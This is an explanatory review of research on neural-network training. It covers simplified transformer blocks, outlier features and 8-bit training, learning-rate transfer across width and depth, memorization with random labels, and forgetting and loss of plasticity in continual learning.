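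Removing the skip connection around the feedforward part was harder, because training slowed sharply and needed a learning rate ten times smaller. Making the activation function more linear, as the theory recommends, seemed to make the problem worse. Instead, He and Hofmann borrowed an existing design in which attention and the feedforward part read the same input and the block adds their outputs. The identity term in attention then carries the input past the feedforward part too, so they could drop the last skip connection without losing speed.

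The remaining component was normalization, which in theory is unnecessary at initialization once the branches are scaled and attention is shaped. Without normalization, the model learned slightly less per step, but each step was faster, so it matched the baseline in running time.

They also tested the blocks in a 16-layer BERT model, which learns to fill in missing words. They trained each version for 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

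| Block | Parameters | Relative speed | GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-LN | 120M | 1.00 | 78.9 |
| Simplified, sequential | 101M | 1.09 | 78.4 |
| Simplified, parallel | 101M | 1.16 | 78.3 |
| Simplified, parallel, no normalization | 101M | 1.20 | none |

The differences in GLUE scores are within the variation between three runs. But the GLUE average is not a very sensitive test, since an earlier design without skip connections still scored 78.0 despite pre-training much more slowly. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the parallel block scored 79.5 against 81.2 for the baseline. The version without normalization has no score because its pre-trained model produced numerical errors on a few sequences.

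On code, the simplified blocks matched Pre-LN when He and Hofmann increased the depth to 72 blocks or tripled the training data. They tested nothing above about 300 million parameters, so the results do not establish that the blocks work in large language models. They also admit that theory alone would not have led them to the design. The theory suggested shaped attention and residual scaling, but they found by experiment that they could remove the value matrices and that a nearly linear activation function did not help.

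### Outlier features and similar tokens

The numerical errors suggest that normalization has an effect during training that the theory of initialization doesn't capture. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024), with Hofmann as last author, studies one side effect of normalization. In trained transformers, a few neurons often have far larger activations than the others in their layer. These outlier features make it hard to store activations in 8 bits, which would save memory and time. If the largest value in a layer is 100 and 127 evenly spaced steps cover the range from 0 to 100, each step is about 0.8, and most values near 1 lose nearly all their detail.

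To measure outliers, He and colleagues take the root mean square $s_j$ of neuron $j$'s activations over all inputs and compute a form of kurtosis:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The result is 1 if all $d$ neurons are equally large, and approaches $d$ if one neuron dwarfs the rest. For example, suppose that a layer has 768 neurons, and that one has $s_j = 100$ while the others have $s_j = 1$. The kurtosis is then

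$$\frac{768\,(100^4 + 767)}{(100^2 + 767)^2} \approx 662$$

Outliers concern individual neurons, while signal propagation concerns angles between tokens. An identity connects the two. Let $X$ be the $T \times d$ matrix of activations, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. A trace does not change when its factors rotate in order, so

$$\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X\, X^\top X) = \mathrm{Tr}(X X^\top X X^\top)$$

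Both $X^\top X$ and $XX^\top$ are symmetric, so each side is the sum of the squared entries of one of these matrices. The diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ are $T s_j^2$, and their squares add up to $T^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)$. Separating them from the rest gives

$$T^2 d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b} (XX^\top)_{ab}^2$$

If all tokens have the same length, the entries of $XX^\top$ are $d$ times the cosines between tokens. Dividing by $T^2 d$ then leaves

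$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{T^2 d}\sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = d \times (\text{average squared cosine})$$

where the average runs over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. The kurtosis can therefore never exceed the right-hand side. In the example with 768 neurons, the average squared cosine must be at least 0.86, so extreme outliers always come with tokens that lie close to one line.

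The reverse does not follow, because the identity does not determine how the left-hand side divides between kurtosis and correlations among neurons. Suppose that every token is the same vector, so that rank collapse is complete. The kurtosis is 1 if the vector's entries are all $1$ or $-1$, but $d$ if only one entry differs from zero. He and colleagues proved that similar tokens raise the kurtosis if the neurons are independent Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ between tokens, but their formula, $1 + 2\rho^2$, never exceeds 3, which is far below the kurtosis of trained models.

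In a Pre-LN model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis in the layer with the worst outliers peaked at over 1,000, and the average correlation between that layer's inputs peaked above 0.8 at a similar point in training. Scaling down the residual branches lowered both peaks, cutting the kurtosis peak about tenfold, but raised perplexity by 0.2. These experiments make a link between similar tokens and outliers plausible for models trained with Adam, but the link is different with other optimizers.

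### The Outlier Protected block

Earlier researchers had blamed the trainable scales and offsets in normalization layers for the outliers. Bobby He and colleagues found that outliers also appeared with simpler normalization layers that have no trainable parameters, so they removed the layers. Unlike the simplified block of 2023, their Outlier Protected block keeps the skip connections and the value matrices. It multiplies the residual branches by a small factor, on the order of $1/\sqrt{L}$, and if necessary rescales the input to the activation function.

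The Outlier Protected block also normalizes the queries and keys before attention compares them. This guards against entropy collapse, in which attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other. Ordinary Pre-LN partly prevents this by limiting the size of the vectors from which the model computes queries and keys. Scaling the residual branches cannot replace this benefit, as a comparison at 320 million parameters showed. A model without any normalization had a perplexity of 17.4 at a safe learning rate. At a higher rate it reached 16.6, but only with a more numerically stable implementation of attention. The Outlier Protected block reached 16.2, the same as Pre-LN.

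On a collection of books, the new block matched Pre-LN at every size:

| Parameters | Pre-LN perplexity | Outlier Protected perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100M | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320M | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2B | 13.9 | 13.9 |

In the largest of these models, kurtosis rose only to about 20, which He and colleagues describe as up to four orders of magnitude lower than with Pre-LN. That cannot be right, because their measure always lies between 1 and 2,048 in a layer of width 2,048, but the reduction is still large. In a separate 7-billion-parameter run, the average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 with normalization and stayed below 10 without it, while the losses matched. That run used only 6 billion tokens, about 4% of what the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. A model with 1.2 billion parameters also kept up with its baseline over 90 billion tokens, which is better evidence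 about long training.

### The role of the optimizer

The optimizer also affects the outliers. Adam adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so it treats individual neurons as special directions. A different optimizer, SOAP, rotates the weights into directions that it estimates from recent gradients, applies Adam there, and rotates back. With SOAP, the outliers stayed small even in models with normalization layers. Smaller learning rates also reduced them. Increasing the constant that Adam adds to its denominator did too, but at 7 billion parameters this slowed learning considerably.

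Tokens were more alike with SOAP than with Adam, but the kurtosis was lower, so similarity between tokens does not fully explain the outliers. The second term of the identity, correlations between neurons, accounted for the difference. Extreme outliers thus seem to need both normalization layers before the branches and an optimizer that works neuron by neuron.

To find the mechanism behind outlier growth, he and colleagues expanded the change in the fourth moment of the activations (the numerator of the kurtosis) in powers of the training update. The linear term can have either sign, but the quadratic term is always positive. Without momentum (averaging of recent gradients), the quadratic term drove the growth of outliers, which would explain why large learning rates make them worse. With momentum, as in normal training, the linear term was larger, so the mechanism is still only partly explained.

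For a practical test, they trained models with 125 million parameters on books and Wikipedia and then converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers. In the table, "high rate" means training without dropout and with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0004.

| Block | Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-LN | Adam, default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
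| Pre-LN | Adam, high rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-LN | SOAP, high rate | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam, default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam, high rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP, high rate | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change alone prevents most of the damage, and using both nearly eliminates it. The figure of 63.4 is unreliable, since it varied by about 50 depending on which data He and colleagues used to set the 8-bit range. An earlier fix, gated attention, also did well with the default settings (16.2 in 8 bits), but lost more accuracy at the high learning rate.

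### Training in 8 bits

Using 8-bit numbers throughout training is harder than converting a finished model, because errors can build up. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues, 2025) attempted this with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Its four authors include Imanol Schlag, who had also worked on the Outlier Protected block, but not Hofmann. Most FP8 training keeps the products inside attention in 16 bits. When the team used FP8 for these too, the Outlier Protected block failed early in training, as did every other existing design they tried.

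They kept the overall plan of the Outlier Protected block and made two changes. First, they froze the trainable scales on the normalized queries and keys, which had grown out of control. This postponed the failure until about 42 billion tokens, when the learning rate began to fall. They then normalized the output of each residual branch before adding it to the skip path, and training succeeded. The new design, called FOG, puts back some of the normalization that the Outlier Protected block had removed, but at the end of each branch instead of the beginning. OLMo 2, an existing open language model, already normalized its branch outputs, queries and keys, so FOG does not descend only from the ETH block.

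A FOG model with 1.5 billion parameters trained without diverging for 420 billion tokens, 14 times the number usually recommended for its size. But this run did not include learning-rate decay, the phase in which the intermediate design had failed. Shorter runs of 125 billion tokens did include it, and their average benchmark scores were close to those of a 16-bit Llama 3 baseline. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained at 8 billion parameters for only 20 billion tokens. At that size, FOG was 35–40% faster than the 16-bit baseline, though an existing method that keeps attention in 16 bits was 34% faster.

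They also found kurtosis useful as an early warning of divergence. In one failed run, it became abnormal after about 3 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at 15 billion. They compute kurtosis for each token and then average over tokens, so their values are not comparable with those in the 2024 paper.

It is unclear whether any large model now uses either block. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open language model, the developers tried ordinary FP8 training late in the 8-billion-parameter run but returned to higher precision when the loss rose after 300 billion tokens. The work on FOG came after that model's training started. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) uses the FOG paper's Llama 3 setup, mostly at 390 million parameters, for research on errors in FP8 training, which does not amount to adopting the block. The Swiss AI Initiative's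 home page for Apertus lists a version 1.5 from 2026 but does not specify its transformer block.

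## Measurements during training: learning rates, generalization and forgetting

Trying many learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. This fails with standard initialization because the best learning rate changes with model size.

The output layer shows why the right learning rate depends on width. It adds up contributions from $d$ neurons. At initialization the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so output weights with variance $1/d$ give an output of normal size. But the weight changes in a gradient step all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up. With learning rate $\eta$, a step changes the output weight of a neuron with activation $h_i$ in proportion to $\eta h_i$, so the output changes in proportion to $\eta \sum_i h_i^2$, which grows like $d$. Doubling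 the width therefore doubles the effect of a step, and a learning rate that works for a narrow network overshoots in a wide one.

### Two rules for scaling width

Two scaling rules correct for this. Both can start from a network whose weights have variance 1 and whose output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i\, \phi(h_i), \qquad \eta = \eta_0 \gamma^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its output weight, and $\gamma$ scales the output, whereas in earlier sections it scaled a residual branch. The NTK parametrization, named after the neural tangent kernel, keeps $\gamma$ constant. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, sets $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{d}$.

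Under either rule, one step changes the output by an amount that does not depend on the width, but the rules differ in how much the step changes $h_i$ inside the network. The gradient for $h_i$ contains the factor $1/(\gamma\sqrt{d})$, so after multiplying by the learning rate, $h_i$ changes by about $\eta_0\gamma/\sqrt{d}$. With constant $\gamma$, this change shrinks as the network gets wider, by a factor of eight between widths 64 and 4,096, while with μP it stays the same.

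A very wide network in the NTK parametrization therefore fits its data by adding up many tiny changes, while its internal representations barely move. This is called lazy training, and in the limit of infinite width the network behaves like a linear model. Under μP the representations keep changing at any width, which is called feature learning. Yang and colleagues found that under μP the best $\eta_0$ carries over from narrow networks to wide ones.

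### Sharpness that does not depend on width

Learning-rate transfer is odd because wide networks under μP still learn faster than narrow ones, yet the best learning rate is the same for both. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), Noci, Meterez, Hofmann and Orvieto looked for an explanation in the curvature of the loss.

They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and multiplied it by $\gamma^2$ to match the scaled learning rate. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta_0\lambda$, so the distance grows if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta_0$. Earlier work had found that the sharpness of neural networks typically rises during training to roughly this threshold and then hovers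 there.

Most of the experiments used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In a three-layer network the best learning rate was 0.7, so the threshold was about 2.9. Under μP, the sharpness rose to the threshold along nearly the same path at every width. Noci and colleagues used a network of width 4,096 to approximate infinite width and measured how much narrower networks differed from it. Over ten passes through the data, the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero, while the gap in loss grew roughly as training time to a power above 0.6 and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel grew roughly as time squared. They call a property "super consistent" if, as with sharpness, differences between model sizes do not accumulate during training.

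They then compared settings with and without transfer:

| Setting | Sharpness as the model grows | Learning-rate transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μP, wider | unchanged | yes |
| μP with $1/\sqrt{L}$ branches, one layer per branch, deeper | nearly unchanged | yes |
| NTK parametrization, wider | falls | no |
| Standard initialization, wider | starts higher | no, but better with warm-up |
| μP with $1/\sqrt{L}$ branches, two layers per branch, deeper | drifts apart | no |
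| Only the output layer trained, wider | fixed at its initial value | only at very large widths |

The larger tests included residual networks trained on ImageNet for a single pass through the data, and small transformers trained on Wikipedia text. The learning rate transferred across width in one of these, a two-layer transformer. In a GPT-2 model, it transferred only imperfectly across depth, and the sharpness was not consistent either.

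### Cause or correlation

Noci and colleagues explain why the sharpness behaves differently under the two rules. With a squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of two matrices. One has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the neural tangent kernel, and the other fades as the errors get smaller. In the NTK parametrization, a wide network's kernel hardly changes, so the sharpness cannot rise to the threshold. For a two-layer linear network, they also proved that the width does not appear in the equations of training under μP. It affects only the random starting point, by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

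It is much less clear whether consistent sharpness causes the learning rate to transfer. Two results suggest it does. A network can't learn features when only its output layer is trained, but the learning rate still transfers once the network is wide enough for its initial sharpness to settle. Warm-up, which starts with a small learning rate and raises it, brought the sharpness of differently sized models to the threshold and improved transfer, though it also affects much besides sharpness. Late in training, sharpness began to fall, earlier in wider models, and the best learning rate shifted slightly at about the same time. This is suggestive but again only a correlation.

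The direction of causation is also unclear. The threshold is $2/\eta_0$, so models trained with the same learning rate should end up with similar sharpness whether or not that rate is the best one. Matching sharpness at the threshold therefore cannot by itself identify the best rate. Noci and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate influences the sharpness as well as the reverse, and they cite an earlier finding that setting the step size to one over the current sharpness works poorly. In networks without skip connections, the sharpness at the best learning rate followed the same path at every depth, but the best rate still shifted further as depth grew. Consistent sharpness is a useful sign that a learning rate will transfer, but because no experiment changed the sharpness alone, the paper does not establish that it is the reason.

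### From $1/\sqrt{L}$ to $1/L$

μP was designed for width. For depth, Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, combined it with residual branches scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$, the factor that also prevents rank collapse at initialization. Hofmann is not an author of this paper, nor of its 2025 successor, though Noci worked on both.

With the scaling, the best learning rate for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 stayed the same as they became wider and deeper, while μP alone gave transfer only across width. Batch normalization without the scaling helped somewhat, but less reliably. Bordelon and colleagues also found good transfer in residual networks and vision transformers (transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens) on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Momentum and the strength of feature learning, $\gamma_0$, transferred too. They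 explained the transfer by deriving a limit of infinite width and depth in which the network still learns features. Their theory uses a network with a single weight matrix in each residual branch, whereas a transformer's branches have several.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, a collaboration led by the chip company Cerebras, showed that this matters. Suppose that a branch multiplies its input $h$ by two weights and a scaling factor $b$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$, the branch's output changes by

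$$b\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2)\,h \;+\; b\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h$$

At initialization the $L$ branches are random and partly cancel, so their sum stays bounded if $b$ is $1/\sqrt{L}$ or smaller. During training their changes tend to line up, as the changes to the output weights did, so each branch can contribute a change of only about $1/L$. For the first term to be this size, $\Delta w$ must be about $1/(bL)$. The second term is smaller than the first by the same factor, about $1/(bL)$.

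If $b = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the factor is $1/\sqrt{L}$, or a tenth at 100 layers. The second term shrinks with depth, so each branch responds almost linearly to its own weights. Training is therefore lazy within each branch, although the network as a whole still learns features. A learning rate tuned on a shallow model, where both terms matter, may not suit a deep one, where only the first does. If $b = 1/L$, the factor does not depend on depth and both terms remain. An analysis of the untrained network cannot show this difference, because $\Delta w$ is zero there and both choices are stable.

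With $1/L$ scaling, every layer of a deep network is nearly the identity before training, which was a concern in the 2020 work on batch normalization. The same calculation shows that, because the changes are aligned, many small contributions can add up to a large one as the network learns.

Dey and colleagues call their version CompleteP. It also adjusts the learning rates of the normalization layers, the weight decay and the small constant in Adam's denominator. They trained Pre-LN language models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each, and only with $1/L$ did the best learning rate and initialization size stay the same. With 20 tokens per parameter and tuned weight decay, the choice of learning rate mattered much less at any depth, but $1/L$ still gave the lowest loss. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings:

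| Shape | Branch factor | Validation loss | Compute relative to μP | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | none (μP) | 2.302 | – | 54.3% |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 2.326 | 19.6% more | 54.3% |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | $1/L$ | 2.286 | 11.8% less | 55.2% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | none (μP) | 2.386 | – | 52.0% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 2.417 | 23.7% more | 50.1% |
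| 179 layers, width 832 | $1/L$ | 2.330 | 34.4% less | 54.3% |

The compute figures are estimates of how much computation each method would need to reach the same loss, based on a curve that Dey and colleagues fitted to three model sizes. The 34.4% applies to an unusually deep and narrow shape, so 11.8% is the relevant figure for a developer free to choose the shape. Dey and colleagues describe their argument about lazy branches as only a heuristic for why transfer fails. It explains why $1/L$ is different, but they did not test whether the fading second term moves the optimum.

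### Useful features from random labels

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still learn nothing useful. The standard demonstration, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2017, replaces the labels of all training images with random ones, which deep networks can memorize completely. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) repeats the experiment with data augmentation. At each step the network trains on a randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured version of the image, or on a blend of two images.

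They divided each network into an encoder and a small projector on top of it, and trained both on the random labels. To test the encoder, they classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar representations.

| Data | Network | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels, augmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
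| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

Memorizing random labels normally removes what little usefulness an untrained encoder has. With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label, but its encoder became far better than it was at the start. Almost all the memorizing happened in the projector, where accuracy on true labels fell to chance, so the full network was useless as a classifier despite its good encoder.

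Anagnostidis and colleagues propose an explanation based on capacity. When they gave each augmented version of an image its own random label, the network could not fit them all in the available training time once there were enough versions. If all versions of an image share one label, the network can use less capacity by giving them similar representations. Consistent with this, the distance between two versions of the same image, relative to the distance between different images, fell from 0.87 before training to 0.68, about the same as with true labels (0.69). Without augmentation, it rose to 0.99.

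Another experiment took 1,000 images and replaced the usual augmentations with 50 different photographs of the same class, which should be ideal. With true labels, accuracy rose from 37% to 83%. With random labels, it was only 12%, compared with 55% for ordinary augmentations. This suggests that when labels are random, the augmented versions have to resemble one another as well as preserve the true class.

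The useful information comes from the augmentations, which people chose because they know that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. All the evidence is from images, and training was very slow. On CIFAR-10, neither the loss nor the encoder improved for 3,000 passes through the data, then both improved rapidly. The capacity argument is a hypothesis with good experimental support, but it doesn't predict which features the network will learn. Lazy training can't explain the result, because the encoder would not change in that limit.

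### Feature learning and forgetting

Feature learning helps when all the training data are available at once, but it can erase what the network learned earlier when tasks arrive one after another. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, including Hofmann and Noci, studied this in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) by varying $\gamma_0$ in μP. Values near 0 make training lazy, and $\gamma_0 = 1$ gives full feature learning.

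In the main experiment, residual networks learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, making five passes through each task's data. The researchers measured forgetting as the relative loss of accuracy on old tasks, so a drop from 40% to 30% counts as worse than a drop from 100% to 80%. In the NTK parametrization, wider networks forgot less. Under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$, width made no difference, which suggests that it had reduced forgetting only by making training lazier.

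Forgetting stayed low up to a certain value of $\gamma_0$ and then rose steeply. Final accuracy over all tasks was best at about $\gamma_0 = 0.1$, at every width tested, whereas with all the data at once the best value was 1. Simulations of an infinitely wide two-layer network gave a similar optimum, though on just 30 handwritten digits and two tasks. For two tasks and a squared loss, the theory gives the rate of forgetting $F$ as

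$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\sum_{i,\,j} \Delta_i\, K_{ij}\, \Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the errors on an old example $i$ and a new example $j$, and $K_{ij}$ is the neural tangent kernel between them. A step on the new example changes the output on the old one in proportion to $K_{ij}$, and the old example suffers if the change goes the wrong way. In lazy training $K$ is fixed. With feature learning, the new task can change it.

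The optimal amount of feature learning is higher when tasks are more similar. When the researchers scrambled fewer pixels between versions of a handwritten-digit task, forgetting rose steeply only at a higher $\gamma_0$, and the optimal $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. (The paper's list of contributions states the reverse, but its abstract and results both support this reading.) With 40 classes per task on Tiny ImageNet, strong feature learning even reduced forgetting. The first task seems to have acted as pretraining, after which the features hardly needed to change. Wider networks did forget less in this setting.

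Graldi and colleagues use these results to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about whether large networks forget less. They confirmed that longer training makes features change more and reduces the benefit of width. But they treat PyTorch's default initialization as equivalent to the NTK parametrization, which is true only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Their learning rate also grows with $\gamma_0^2$, and they suggest that a learning rate above its optimum might trigger the sharp rise in forgetting, so feature learning may not be the only cause. They didn't test language models, or remedies such as replaying old examples.

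### Why networks stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025), which Hofmann wrote with seven others at ETH and Apple, explains how gradient descent can get stuck in this state.

Joudaki and colleagues describe two traps. A frozen unit is a neuron whose activation function is flat for every input it receives, such as a ReLU neuron whose input is always negative. The gradient for its incoming weights has the slope of the activation function as a factor, and that slope is zero, so those weights never change. Cloned units are neurons in the same layer that always compute the same value. If they also receive the same error signal, their gradients are equal and they remain clones. Joudaki and colleagues proved that this can happen even if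 the individual weights differ, provided that certain sums of incoming and outgoing weights match. The result holds for SGD, and for Adam if it starts when the units are already clones.

To test the second trap, they trained a network, widened it by copying its neurons, and continued training. The copies stayed identical under plain SGD. But in fully connected networks, a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient began to separate them, and dropout also separated them. Vision transformers escaped the trap but did not move far from it. The traps are therefore exact only for perfect copies and are often unstable, so the paper's term "irreversible" is too strong for ordinary noisy training.

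The paper argues more broadly that low-rank representations help a network generalize on a fixed task but hinder later learning, though it does not demonstrate this. The evidence for the benefit comes from earlier work, particularly on neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give all images of a class nearly the same representation. The evidence for the harm comes from training four kinds of network on a sequence of 40 five-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet. As training accuracy fell, the number of dead or duplicate units rose and the effective rank of the representations dropped. Networks with normalization layers generally kept a higher rank and had fewer of these units. Because these changes occurred together, the experiment doesn't show whether low rank caused the decline in accuracy.

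Their theorem doesn't show that networks whose rank has stabilized will contain clones, although they infer this from it. It gives a lower bound on how much an activation function raises the rank of a layer's features, and the bound leaves no room for a further increase only if every correlation between neurons is 0, 1 or −1. But the theorem compares features before and after an activation function with the weights held fixed. The next weight matrix can lower the rank again, so the rank can be stable without clones. They also say that pressure to raise the rank can do damage by pushing neurons into the flat part of the activation function, where they freeze.

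Earlier tests also count against a simple link. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examined feature rank, dead units and weight size as possible causes, with largely negative results. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that no existing explanation, including falling rank, was sufficient in every setting tested. In a later experiment by Joudaki and colleagues, switching halfway from SGD to a method that keeps injecting randomness raised the rank and lowered the loss on a changing task. This remedy is promising, but the added randomness could have helped by reviving frozen units as well as by raising the rank.
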